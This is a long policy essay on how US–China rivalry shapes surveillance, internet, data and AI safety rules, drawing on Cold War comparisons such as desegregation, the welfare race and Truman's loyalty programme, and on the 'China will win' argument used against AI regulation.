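If resembling its rival would harm a country politically more than a safeguard would benefit it, the country does best to do the opposite of its rival. It then gives up even a useful safeguard if the rival has it.

Suppose there are two safeguards. State A is known for limits on police surveillance and state B for official review of AI models before release. Each state would have both safeguards without the rivalry, worth 4 points, but instead keeps only the one it is known for, worth 2. Both populations are worse protected, and neither state has gained any speed. This differs from the usual race to the bottom because each state drops a rule that its rival keeps.

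Inspections can be enough in an assurance game, but they would backfire between powers that define themselves against each other, because a power that learns its rival has kept its rule has a reason to drop its own.

### Internet freedom and cyber sovereignty

The longest-running example in digital policy is the argument over who should control the internet. In January 2010, shortly after Google disclosed that hackers in China had attacked it, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton made internet freedom an explicit aim of American foreign policy and warned of a new "information curtain." The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the campaign information imperialism. That June, the Chinese government asserted in a white paper that the internet within China's territory fell under Chinese sovereignty. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2015, Xi Jinping made it a principle of Chinese diplomacy that states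 should respect each other's "cyber sovereignty," their right to govern the internet within their own borders.

By 2013 Beijing had come to associate several restraints on government with the West. That year the Communist Party circulated an internal directive, known as Document No. 9, that warned officials against constitutional democracy, civil society and Western ideas of journalism. A Chinese official who wanted a freer press for practical reasons, such as exposing local corruption, now had to defend something the Party had identified as a foreign threat.

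Nicholas Wright pointed out in a 2018 essay for *Foreign Affairs* that each government could regard its own moves as defensive. China and Russia may see their efforts to bring the internet under national control as a way to keep order at home, while other governments see an attack on their way of life. In 2022 the United States and 60 partners issued a Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which aimed for an open network. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua had already described American technology alliances as a "digital iron curtain", so the American and Chinese governments were now accusing each other of building such a barrier.

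China began building its Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, in the late 1990s, long before Clinton's speech. A one-party state also has its own reasons to control news, so the contrast does not explain Chinese censorship. But the rivalry probably made the controls harder to criticise from inside the country.

It is difficult to find a safeguard that the United States rejected because China had it. China passed a general law on personal data in 2021, and Congress had not passed one by the end of 2024, but opponents of an American privacy law mostly objected to its cost and its effect on state laws. The public does not associate every policy with the rival that adopts it. Few Americans had heard of the Chinese data law, though many had heard of Chinese censorship.

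### How officials' language changed

Bode, Ducci and Lee (2025), in *Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"*, examined official American statements on technology and China from January 2009 to March 2024. They looked for recurring storylines, including their characters, what caused events, and what should happen next. The four main storylines were about national control of technology, strategic industries, the weakness of global supply chains, and democracies against autocracies.

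Until about 2013, US officials mostly told a story in which trade would make the United States and China richer and conflict less likely. From Obama's second term onwards, they gradually replaced it with one about competition between great powers, and came to describe China, once a possible partner, as an opponent that wanted to overturn the international order. Many officials, analysts and academics repeated and adjusted the new story until it seemed like common sense, and this narrowed the policies that people in Washington could respectably propose. Bode and colleagues found no sign of a master plan behind the change.

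Official strategy documents show how much the US government's view of China changed. In 2002 the Bush administration predicted that China would eventually find that political freedom is the only source of national greatness. In 2017 the Trump administration rejected the idea that engagement would turn rivals into friendly powers. The Biden administration saw the central division as one between democracies and autocracies, and officials often spoke of digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its population.

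China's official statements also changed, but in a different way. In 2012 Xinhua described interdependence and competition as coexisting. From 2019 the government accused the United States of attacking Chinese technology companies to protect its "digital hegemony." But Beijing has not accepted being cast as democracy's opponent. It accuses Washington of being undemocratic, both at home and in trying to run the world, and calls for "the democratization of the international order." Both governments therefore claim the word "democracy," but mean very different things by it.

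Studying language this way can show that a story and policies changed together, but not that the story caused the policies. Realist scholars, who explain foreign policy mainly by the balance of power, would say that American officials changed their story because China grew stronger. One detail in the study by Bode and colleagues partly supports this view. In the 1980s, American writers told similar stories of decline about Japan and Germany, which were democracies and allies, so alarm over a technological rival evidently does not require an ideological enemy.

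The new narrative did not end all cooperation. The Biden administration twice renewed the 1979 US–China agreement on scientific cooperation for only six months, but in December 2024 the two governments extended it for five years. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) adds that dividing the world in two may misrepresent where AI capabilities are, and calls for researchers to look more closely at other countries.

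### AI safety as a foreign idea

Either rival can come to associate AI safety rules with the other. In the American version, international rules are a way for outsiders to control American technology. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration complained that many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or values at odds with America's, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

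Chinese accounts describe American talk of values and safety as cover for an attempt to hold China back. A Chinese state report in 2023 accused Washington of putting "democracy" and "human rights" labels on technology to "fabricate excuses for its technological blockade." The scholar Cai Cuihong, in a commentary translated as *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, includes institutional rules among the advantages that a few countries use to dominate the global order. On that view, an American proposal for common safety standards is suspect whatever its content, because setting the rules would itself give the United States an advantage.

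China has some reason for suspicion, because the United States invites it to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while restricting its supply of advanced chips. A Chinese official who wanted to let foreign inspectors into data centres would have to explain why a country that restricts China's chip supply should see how China uses the chips it has.

Still, neither government has dismissed AI safety as its rival's idea. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing and human control of AI, and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development. In July 2025, three days after the United States released its AI Action Plan, China's premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. As Washington moved away from international rules, Beijing gained by presenting itself as their defender. In this case, the contrast between them may have raised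 China's declared standard while lowering that of the United States, as in a complementary spiral.

The argument that the United States and China define their AI policies against each other is weakened by the other reasons each had for its choices. The Trump administration distrusted international bodies on subjects unrelated to China, such as health and climate, and might have rejected global AI rules anyway. China's controls on what its chatbots may produce stem from domestic politics. The wish to differ from a rival probably has more effect on joint commitments, such as inspections and sharing information about accidents, because no government can accept those without visibly agreeing with its rival.

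### Wright's prediction about surveillance

In his 2018 essay, Wright argued that AI could let governments make their citizens rich while keeping tight control over them, which would be the first plausible alternative to liberal democracy since the Cold War. But he thought the contrast with this competitor "may perhaps strengthen liberal democracies."

Wright's reasoning started from the human habit of dividing the world into us and them. Most people find data policy boring and ignore the risks of surveillance. Wright thought they might pay more attention once they could see those risks in a real and frightening regime, and that governments and technology companies in democracies would then have to explain how they were different. He also expected countries with strong traditions of liberty to use the new technology differently from countries without them. His example was Total Information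 Awareness, an American project from the early 2000s to combine medical, financial and other data about individuals. Congress cut its funding after protests, though parts of the project survived out of public view.

Wright hoped for this outcome but thought it depended on policy. He wanted strict limits on domestic surveillance, a break-up of the largest technology companies, and a ban on governments using combined personal data except for a few purposes such as counterterrorism. *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2019), which he edited, warned that the United States might itself "drift to a surveillance state."

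The contrast entered political language, and some limits followed. In March 2023 President Biden restricted federal agencies' use of commercial spyware, and his administration admitted that democratic governments had also misused such tools against their own citizens. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments then led by the United States, published principles for the lawful use of surveillance technology, but each member applies them through its own laws, which differ widely. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, which many Europeans associate with China. The ban was fairly easy to pass because no member state was running a general social scoring scheme.

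Limits on established American powers fared much worse, as one week in April 2024 shows. On 20 April Biden signed a two-year extension of Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, including messages these foreigners receive from Americans. The new law widened the range of companies that must assist. An amendment to require a warrant for searching Americans' messages had failed in the House of Representatives, 212 to 212. On 24 April Biden signed a law that forbids data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries. The House had also voted to stop American agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never took up that bill.

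Congress thus protected Americans from Chinese surveillance more readily than from American surveillance. Wright had assumed that people who feared a surveillance state would want to avoid resembling it. But they can also respond by keeping that state out while leaving their own agencies alone, and may even give those agencies more power to keep it out. This does not prove Wright wrong, because American law might have restricted surveillance even less without the Chinese example. But where pressure for privacy grew, it also had other sources. IGCC, a University of California research institute on global conflict, published a review of Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires* that credited consumers' worries with moving Washington towards European-style rules.

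### Segregation and the Soviet audience

The Cold War offers better evidence that a rival can raise standards. In December 1952 the US Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which the Supreme Court ruled in 1954 against racial segregation in public schools. The department urged the justices to consider racial discrimination in light of the world struggle between freedom and tyranny, and wrote that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills." It also quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson on the damage discrimination did to American foreign relations.

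The legal historian Mary Dudziak made the best-known case for this influence in a 1988 article, *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*. She argued that the ruling served American foreign policy. The United States was trying to persuade new states in Asia and Africa to prefer its system to the Soviet one, while the Soviet press was telling them about lynchings and segregated schools. Ending segregation would weaken a Soviet argument, so even people who cared little about Black Americans' rights had a reason to support desegregation.

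The rivalry's contribution is hard to measure. Civil rights lawyers had been fighting school segregation in court since the 1930s, and the opinion in *Brown* does not mention foreign policy. The rivalry also let segregationists attack integration as a communist plot. The State Department withheld passports from the singer Paul Robeson and the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who both criticised American racism abroad. Foreign audiences heard about the ruling more easily than they could follow its enforcement. Ten years after the ruling, only about 2% of Black children in the South went to school with white children.

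The present rivalry with China has also had mixed effects on rights in the United States, though on a smaller scale. Jia (2024), in *American Law in the New Global Conflict*, found that the competition has reduced some rights, through espionage prosecutions, bans on property ownership and bans on Chinese platforms, and modestly expanded others. His main example of expansion concerns the State Department's practice of barring some diplomats from working on particular countries because of supposed foreign ties. The number of employees under such restrictions rose from 168 in 2016 to 307 in 2017. Andy Kim, later a congressman, had been barred from working on Korea even though he had not asked to work on it. In a 2020 survey by an association of Asian-American diplomats, 70% of 132 respondents thought the process was biased.

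The diplomats and their allies argued that the restrictions were unfair and wasted people the country needed to compete with China. This argument suited an administration that wanted to present democracy as an American strength. Secretary of State Antony Blinken lifted more than half of the restrictions in 2021 and stopped issuing new ones in March 2023. Jia notes that this served the administration's larger aims with fairly little sacrifice. The rivalry had also helped cause the problem, because suspicion of China had apparently made the restrictions more common.

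### The welfare race

The historian Eric Hobsbawm attributed the Western welfare state to fear of communism. He thought that Stalin, despite the harm he did at home, had been "good for the common people in the West." Public social spending in 18 rich democracies rose from 10.6% of GDP in 1960 to 21.5% in 1990.

Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter?*, tested whether a country's social spending rose faster, as a share of the economy, when it was rising in the rival bloc. They used yearly data from 1961 to 1989 for 16 West European countries and five communist ones (the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria). They controlled for wealth, growth, employment, the share of old people and the existing level of spending. They weighted the rival countries equally, by proximity or by the size of their economies, and tested each weighting for an effect in the same year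 and one year later.

The link was positive and statistically significant in five of the six versions. It also held when Obinger and Schmitt allowed for countries copying others in their own bloc. But the details fit the theory less well:

- The effect was strongest in the 1970s and weaker in the 1980s. For the 1960s the estimate was negative, though not distinguishable from zero.
- For Western Europe on its own there was no clear effect over the whole period, only in the 1970s.
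- Distance did not matter as expected. People near the border could watch the other side's television, so the pressure should have been greatest there.
- Large communist parties in the West did not strengthen the effect.

Another difficulty with the method is that every West European country has the same score in any given year when all rival countries count equally. The test then depends largely on how two blocs moved together over 29 years, and anything else that affected both could produce the same pattern. Obinger and Schmitt checked for common trends and for the oil crises of the 1970s, and their result held. This is reasonable evidence of a welfare race, but weaker than a sample of 21 countries might suggest.

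A later study, *The Impact of System Competition on Social Policy* (Obinger, 2025), concludes that the rivalry changed social policy much more in the communist countries. Their governments could not win legitimacy through free elections, and their citizens compared their lives with those in the West. About 3.6 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. *Kampf der Systeme?* (Torp, 2024) compares the two Germanies' pension policies and likewise finds that the rivalry mattered far more in the East.

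These governments raised only the standards on which they had chosen to compete. East Germany guaranteed its citizens a right to work in 1950, in a law whose preamble contrasted this with unemployment in West Germany, but it later built a wall to stop them from leaving. The communist economies also could not afford the spending on such guarantees, which according to Obinger contributed to their collapse.

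### When contrast raises a standard

Welfare policy also moved in opposite directions within the West. In much of Western Europe, social and Christian democrats presented the welfare state as a third way between American capitalism and Soviet communism. In the United States, conservatives called it a slippery slope to socialism. Obinger considers this one reason Roosevelt's 1944 promise of a "Second Bill of Rights", covering social and economic security, was never fulfilled. During the McCarthy era, anti-communists also drove reform-minded officials from government.

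Western Europe and the United States both opposed the Soviet Union, so hostility alone cannot explain why they treated welfare programmes differently. European supporters could cite programmes older than the Soviet Union, including Bismarck's social insurance in the 1880s. American supporters had a shorter tradition to cite, and their opponents could more easily make such programmes look foreign. Opponents could do the same to a duty to test frontier AI models. Its American supporters would do better to compare it with the approval of new medicines or aircraft, which Americans have long accepted, than to recommend it because Europe or China has something similar.

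If a rival is known for lacking a safeguard, the political damage in the earlier example falls on the state that drops it. That state will then keep even a burdensome safeguard, as long as the burden is smaller than the damage from looking like the rival. Limits on social scoring and on face recognition in public places may benefit from this, because many people in democracies connect those technologies with China. Rules on testing models for dangerous abilities have no such advantage, because China is not known for neglecting them.

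An audience also has to be able to see the standard and act on it. East Germans could compare their shops with West Germany's and leave, and new states could choose between two patrons. Countries that buy AI systems today may be able to apply similar pressure if they care how a supplier treats its own citizens. They can more easily judge a published law than the quality of a secret test, so pressure to raise standards should affect statutes more than enforcement, as it did with school desegregation.

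Someone at home must also want the safeguard enough to cite the rival as a reason for it. Civil rights lawyers and Asian-American diplomats had clear grievances and organisations to press them. People often do not know when an agency has bought their data from a broker. The companies and agencies that would lose from a limit on these purchases are aware of them, and can cite China to argue against it.

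The kind of rivalry may also matter. Obinger and Schmitt found no welfare race in the 1960s. They suggest that military worries dominated that decade and that détente moved the competition into other areas in the 1970s, though this is only their guess about a pattern in the data. If they are right, AI safeguards have better prospects when the United States and China compete over whose citizens live better with AI than when their governments see it mainly as a weapon.

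## How rivals come to resemble each other

Rival governments converge when they adopt more and more of each other's methods, even if they still insist on how different they are. Convergence need not lower any standard, because a state may copy a good safeguard. But if it copies its rival's use of secret files or tight control of private companies, its citizens lose protections that the rival's citizens may never have had.

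### Three reasons to expect convergence

The American political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941), in *The Garrison State*, considered whether the world was moving towards states in which soldiers, the "specialists on violence," hold the most power. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Bombing puts civilians in as much danger as soldiers, which he called the "socialization of danger."
2. A government that expects such a war judges every social change by what it adds to fighting strength.
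3. Officers learn to manage industry and public opinion, and replace businessmen as the dominant group.
4. To keep up morale and production, they make everyone work, suppress rival parties and replace elections with plebiscites.

Lasswell expected these rulers to keep praising democracy after abolishing it in practice. He also thought they would need regular war scares to make people accept fewer consumer goods. Countries could end up alike without copying one another, because the same weapons threatened them all. He considered this future probable but not inevitable. The third step looks the weakest, since civilians can also organise a country for total war, as they did in Britain and the United States during the Second World War.

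Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states more alike. No world government protects them, so each has to protect itself, and those that ignore successful methods fall behind. States therefore copy whoever is winning. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, for example, other powers copied its general staff. But governments have to be able to tell which methods brought success, and this is easier with armies than with censorship. China grew rich while it controlled the internet, but it also had cheap labour, foreign investment and good engineers, so an American official cannot easily tell whether the controls helped.

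In February 1946 the diplomat George Kennan sent a long telegram from Moscow that became a basis for the American policy of containing Soviet power. He judged the Soviet Union much weaker than the West as a whole, and thought communism spread mainly where societies were already unhealthy, so a confident society was a good defence. He also worried about American fear of Russia, and thought better public information would reduce "hysterical anti-Sovietism." He concluded that the greatest danger was that Americans would "become like those with whom we are coping." If Kennan was right about Soviet weakness, copying Soviet methods would have been bad strategy as well as bad for freedom.

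These arguments imply different timing. On Waltz's account, a state copies its rival after the rival visibly succeeds. Kennan's warning suggests that a state may do so after a fright, whether or not the rival's methods work. If Lasswell was right, both states should change at about the same time.

### The loyalty programme of 1947

Thirteen months after Kennan's telegram, President Truman ordered loyalty checks on the whole federal civil service. Under Executive Order 9835 (1947), an agency could dismiss any employee it had "reasonable grounds" to believe was disloyal. Evidence could include spying or treason, but also "sympathetic association" with any group that the Attorney General had designated as subversive. Accused employees had a right to a hearing, a lawyer and an appeal, but investigators could withhold informants' names, so many employees could not question their accusers.

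*Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) later made the test harsher by changing it to "reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty, so an agency no longer had to show grounds for believing the person was disloyal.

The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* estimates that in the programme's peak years, 1947 to 1956, the government screened more than five million workers and dismissed about 2,700, or roughly one in 1,850, while another 12,000 resigned. The programme frightened many more people than it dismissed.

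The Attorney General's list was also used beyond its official purpose. The Justice Department published it in December 1947. It named about 90 organisations, none of which had received notice or a hearing. State governments, defence contractors and even hotels then used it to refuse people work or otherwise discriminate against them. Within the programme, membership was supposed to be only one piece of evidence. But in May 1948 the chairman of the board that supervised the programme told colleagues that links to listed groups accounted for "the overwhelming number of cases", according to History News Network's *The Attorney General's List of Subversive Organizations*.

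The timing suggests that rivalry with the Soviet Union contributed to the growth of the American loyalty programme. *Prelude to McCarthyism* (Goldstein, 2006) describes how officials began to wind down the wartime system in late 1945, when many Americans still expected good relations with Moscow. Attorney General Tom Clark drafted an order to abolish the committee in charge and pass its work to the Civil Service Commission. A little over a year later, when relations were much worse, Clark argued for a far larger programme.

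Yet Clark himself estimated that the government employed only about two dozen Communists. Three weeks before signing the order, Truman wrote privately that the country was "perfectly safe so far as Communism is concerned." Republicans had just won both houses of Congress after a campaign about Communists in government, and Truman had appointed a commission on loyalty two weeks after the election. Truman's adviser Clark Clifford later said his "greatest regret" from decades in government was not doing more to stop the programme. Soviet agents had worked inside the wartime government, so the fear had some basis. But the size of the programme probably owed more to Truman's political opponents and the FBI, which wanted wider powers, than to any danger Truman saw.

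There is also no sign that American officials had studied the Soviet example. They had an American precedent in the Hatch Act of 1939, which barred members of groups advocating the overthrow of the government from federal jobs. By May 1942 the government had a secret list of 47 groups, 21 of them Japanese and only 12 Communist or Communist fronts. The programme therefore fits Kennan's warning better than Waltz's theory, because Washington punished people for their associations and hid their accusers, as Moscow did far more brutally, but apparently without copying Moscow.

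### Why no garrison state emerged

In other areas the American government changed much less than many people had expected. Aaron Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, studied how it raised money and soldiers for the Cold War and how it directed arms production, military research and supporting industries, mainly from 1945 to about 1961. For each activity he looked at proposals that had serious support at the time but lost, and found that the main ones would all have required a more powerful and intrusive state.

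Friedberg explained these outcomes mainly by institutions and ideas. Congress and the president shared power, so opponents had many chances to block a plan for central control. Many Americans, including some of the country's highest officials, distrusted strong government, and interest groups could use this distrust against plans they disliked for selfish reasons. He acknowledged that some opponents were racists defending "states' rights" and others were isolationists. But he thought their resistance helped the American economy stay inventive and let the United States outlast the Soviet Union.

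This doesn't refute Waltz, because the Soviet method proved less successful. But it shows the risk of copying a rival before knowing how well its methods work. Many influential Americans at the time believed that the country needed a much stronger state to survive than it ended up with.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner had suggested another explanation, that nuclear weapons allowed even a weak government to have a formidable military. Friedberg replied that other nuclear strategies also had strong support and would have required a far stronger state. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and responded to them very differently. Some critics thought the United States had become a garrison state. Friedberg conceded that the government had grown a great deal, but argued that it could have grown much more. This argument is more convincing if the rejected plans came close to adoption.

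He does not try to measure the Cold War's effects on law, education or culture, so his book's argument is compatible with the loyalty programme. Domin (2002), reviewing the book, went further and attributed the American victory to a government that did not infringe its citizens' political freedoms. The people who lost their jobs because they belonged to an organisation are evidence against that claim. The divided government that blocked economic planning did little to protect them. Congress had pressed for the purge, and in March 1947 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal over a federal employee's dismissal on loyalty grounds.

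The same difference could matter for AI. Companies have the money and lawyers to resist government control of their business, but people the government suspects of disloyalty usually have few allies.

The fear of a garrison state doesn't settle whether to compete with a rival, because both sides can appeal to it. According to The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State*, opponents of American intervention abroad said it would militarise the country for good, and supporters answered that a Europe under German control would militarise it too.

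### Competitive antiliberalism

The historian Rana Mitter (2025) argued in *Competitive Antiliberalism* that the United States and China no longer represent a liberal project and an authoritarian one. Both now want self-sufficiency, expect other countries to fit in with their needs, and tie large companies closely to government aims. In 2023 Xi Jinping called for greater self-reliance, and in his January 2025 inaugural address Donald Trump promised that America would "once again be self-sufficient." Mitter also noted that the United States has closed most of its foreign aid programmes. China has mainly offered poorer states loans, often at high interest, so the two countries' approaches to these states may become more alike.

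Mitter's evidence for a resemblance is stronger than his evidence that the rivalry caused it. It comes largely from leaders' statements and from the first months of Trump's second term. The causes he gives are mostly domestic or much older than the rivalry. In the United States, he stresses anger over lost industrial jobs, and in China, the memory of 1854 to 1930, when an agency run by British officials controlled the country's tariffs. Some of the American jobs went to China, but this means that China affected American politics through trade rather than by serving as a model. Both political cultures now celebrate masculinity, but Mitter himself sees "very little, if any, direct connection" between them in this respect.

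He also acknowledges large differences. American leaders still depend on elections, and Americans can use an open internet. Even in its most open periods, China has had much more intrusive barriers to foreign business than the United States. He thinks a future American government might return to internationalism, though its allies would find it harder to trust.

In *China and the U.S. AI Race* (2025), an undergraduate honours thesis at Duke University, Alistair Simmons applied a similar idea to AI policy. Simmons compared regulations, court cases, company reports and scientific papers from both countries, and concluded that Washington is increasingly mirroring Beijing's protectionism. Simmons therefore rejected the usual contrast between a Chinese state that controls technology and an American one that leaves it alone. One of the thesis's key terms is "mimetic rivalry," an idea associated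 with the French thinker René Girard, who argued that people learn what to want by imitating others and so end up competing for the same things.

Similar documents alone cannot show imitation. The United States was protecting industries long before China was a competitor. In 1987 it helped fund Sematech, a group of American chipmakers trying to catch up with Japan. Any strong competitor might therefore have the same effect on American policy. Simmons also treats the overlap as an opportunity, because governments that want similar things from AI may find it easier to talk about its dangers.

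### Data rules and the sale of TikTok

Data policies allow a closer test of whether a rival caused a policy or was a pretext for it, because the order of events is fairly clear. A rival is the cause if the government would not have acted without it. It is a pretext if officials wanted the policy anyway and cited the rival to win support.

China acted first, after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 that the US National Security Agency was collecting vast amounts of private data from around the world. In February 2014 Beijing put internet policy under a new central body. Its Cybersecurity Law of 2016 required operators of critical systems to store personal data inside China, and Chinese companies needed approval to send data abroad. Ziyuan Wang (2025), in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, argues that Beijing wanted to protect itself against subversion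 but that its new access to company data alarmed Washington. This created a security dilemma, in which Beijing saw American restrictions on Chinese companies as hostile and began building separate systems.

In Wang's account, the Obama administration disagreed with China about the internet but did not try to separate the two countries' technology, and in 2015 it reached an agreement with Beijing on cyberattacks. He says this changed after Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, when American officials began to treat Chinese data collection as a tool for subversion. Wang teaches at China Foreign Affairs University, and his view of Beijing's motives is rather generous, though he recognises that the rules also helped the government monitor its own people.

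The United States now has its own rules. In 2024 it banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to adversaries, and in April 2025 a Justice Department rule took effect that restricts bulk transfers of such data to China and several other countries. China clearly helped prompt these rules, as the United States had helped prompt China's. But each government was guarding against a threat, which it could do without admiring the other's methods. In July 2020 the European Union's highest court restricted transfers even to an ally, striking down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States because of American surveillance.

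The American rules protect people from foreign buyers, and they lower a standard only if a government treats them as a substitute for limits on its own agencies.

TikTok is a more doubtful case. In August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on dealings with its Chinese owner, ByteDance, warning that Beijing could use the app to track federal employees, collect material for blackmail and spread disinformation. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump, who by then opposed a ban, repeatedly delayed enforcement. In January 2026 a group led by the American companies Oracle and Silver Lake took control of the American business. The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026) reported that in August the White House let federal employees use the app on government devices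 again, saying it no longer threatened national security.

Critics regard this as proof that the threat was a pretext. In a July 2026 Techdirt post, Mike Masnick noted that ByteDance still owned 19.9% of the company and that users had kept the same app. He argued that the worries disappeared once Trump had in effect given control to his friends. The remaining stake is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2024 law set the limit at 20%. The House also passed the law by 360 votes to 58, before anyone knew who the buyers would be. Concern about China was probably a real cause of the law, but Masnick's suspicion is more plausible about how the Trump administration later used it.

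The TikTok sale made American practice more like China's. China has blocked Facebook and Twitter since 2009 and often requires foreign internet companies to work through Chinese partners. The American law professor Tim Wu argued in 2020 that countries that shut out foreign platforms should not expect free access to users elsewhere. Retaliating on these grounds makes the two countries more alike, even if those who support it dislike the Chinese system. One important difference remained, since TikTok could challenge the American law in open court, although it lost.

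### State shares and open models

The Chinese and US governments now both own parts of technology companies, but the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it brings. In 2016 a Chinese regulator proposed that the state take at least 1% of certain media companies, with a board seat and the right to review content, and ByteDance had accepted such an arrangement by 2021. The US government got less control from a larger stake in August 2025, when it converted $8.9 billion in grants into about 10% of the chipmaker Intel without getting a board seat.

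China was one reason for the American chip subsidies, which Congress approved in 2022 partly to rely less on Asian factories. It is less clear that China was the reason the government turned them into shares. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the idea mainly as a fair return for taxpayers. The government also owned most of General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, when no foreign rival was involved. Whatever the motive, a government that owns part of a chipmaker gains when companies buy more chips, so it has a new reason to oppose AI rules that might reduce demand.

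Waltz's argument fits open-weight AI models better, since anyone can download and run their trained parameters. In a report on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. According to *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, the chairs wanted to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

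Both recommendations resemble Chinese policy. Beijing had told state companies in 2022 to replace foreign software by 2027, and Chinese developers had won users abroad by releasing their models openly. China looks like a cause here because its success is visible and the chairs wanted to match it. The security concern could still be a pretext for protecting American developers. One way to check is to see whether the chairs accept a Chinese model that passes independent security tests. Open release matters for safeguards because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

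### Surveillance without a rival

American surveillance grew mainly for reasons unrelated to China. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government demanded data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, so that it could trace terrorist funding. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. The technique resembles Chinese monitoring of political speech, but the plan was not a response to China.

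America's influence on China is easier to see than the reverse. Chinese officials cited Snowden's revelations as a reason for tighter control of the internet. But the Communist Party had feared since the end of the Cold War that Western ideas would gradually undermine its rule, so the American example was partly a cause and partly a convenient argument for something the Party already wanted.

It is also uncertain whether Chinese surveillance works well enough to give American officials a successful example to copy. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded incidents of public dissent in China have continued to rise as digital control has deepened. Protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country in 2022 despite heavy censorship. Carrozza and colleagues accept that face recognition and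 tracking have made it much harder to organise anonymously, and that surveillance may prevent some protests, which would not appear in the records.

Carrozza and colleagues list Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the countries that want surveillance systems such as face recognition, and attribute this to leaders' wish for more control over their populations. None of these countries is competing with China for leadership in AI, so surveillance methods can spread without a great-power rivalry.

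### What rivals profess and what they do

Rivals can converge in their methods and aims while differentiating themselves in their public language. Leaders choose that language partly for voters and foreign audiences, who notice contrasts, while agencies choose methods to deal with threats, often in secret. China and the Trump administration, for example, have become more alike in pursuing self-reliance but have moved further apart in what they say about trade. China praises global free trade, which the Trump administration openly rejects. The gap between language and practice would be wider in Lasswell's garrison states, which would keep the language of democracy without its institutions.

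Studies of convergence should measure statements and practices separately. They should also measure the distance between China and the United States, not just the direction of change. Suppose China moves from 7 to 9 on an invented scale of surveillance and the United States moves from 2 to 4. The gap is still 5, so they have not converged, but both populations have lost some privacy, which could still be a race to the bottom.

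Several kinds of evidence could help to explain why a particular practice changed:

| Evidence | Convergence | Mutual differentiation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A state adopts a method after its rival succeeds with it or uses it as a threat | A state drops a method after people come to associate it with the rival | Change follows events unrelated to the rival |
| Private discussions | Officials ask how to match or answer the rival | Officials worry about looking like the rival | Officials rarely mention the rival |
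| Countries outside the rivalry | Most do not make the same change | Most do not make the same change | Many make the same change |
| The rival gives up the method | Support for it weakens | It becomes easier to defend | Little changes |

Private records are often the best evidence of how much officials fear a rival, because officials have reasons to exaggerate its influence in public. Truman's 1947 loyalty order described any disloyal government employee as a threat to democracy, but three weeks earlier he had dismissed the Communist "bugaboo" in a private letter. Researchers with only the order would overestimate how much he feared Soviet infiltration. Most of the comparable records on TikTok, Intel and Chinese AI models are still closed.

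## Using a foreign rival as an argument against AI rules

American companies and politicians have often argued that if the United States regulates AI, China will win. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up AI safety rules to beat its rival. People who hold this belief think moving a month faster adds more to national security than oversight could, so the government should win first and deal with the dangers afterwards.

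### From Facebook to the midterms

In April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before the US Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that strict rules on facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors." A press photographer captured a page of his notes, which included an answer in case a senator proposed splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

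Over the next few years, other companies and their lobbyists used the same argument against competition and privacy laws. In a 2021 paper, a trade association for Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and others called four competition bills a threat to national security, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to groups that were linked to the industry or had received money from it. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill because the country was in "a global race with China." Meanwhile, China was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its own competition law and writing data-protection rules.

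In 2024, opponents of a California bill called SB 1047 extended the argument to AI safety rules. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated reason was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses.

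In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In its response, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI also objected to a patchwork of state laws, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic cited China too, but partly to argue for a safeguard, the ability of federal agencies to test any powerful AI system quickly.

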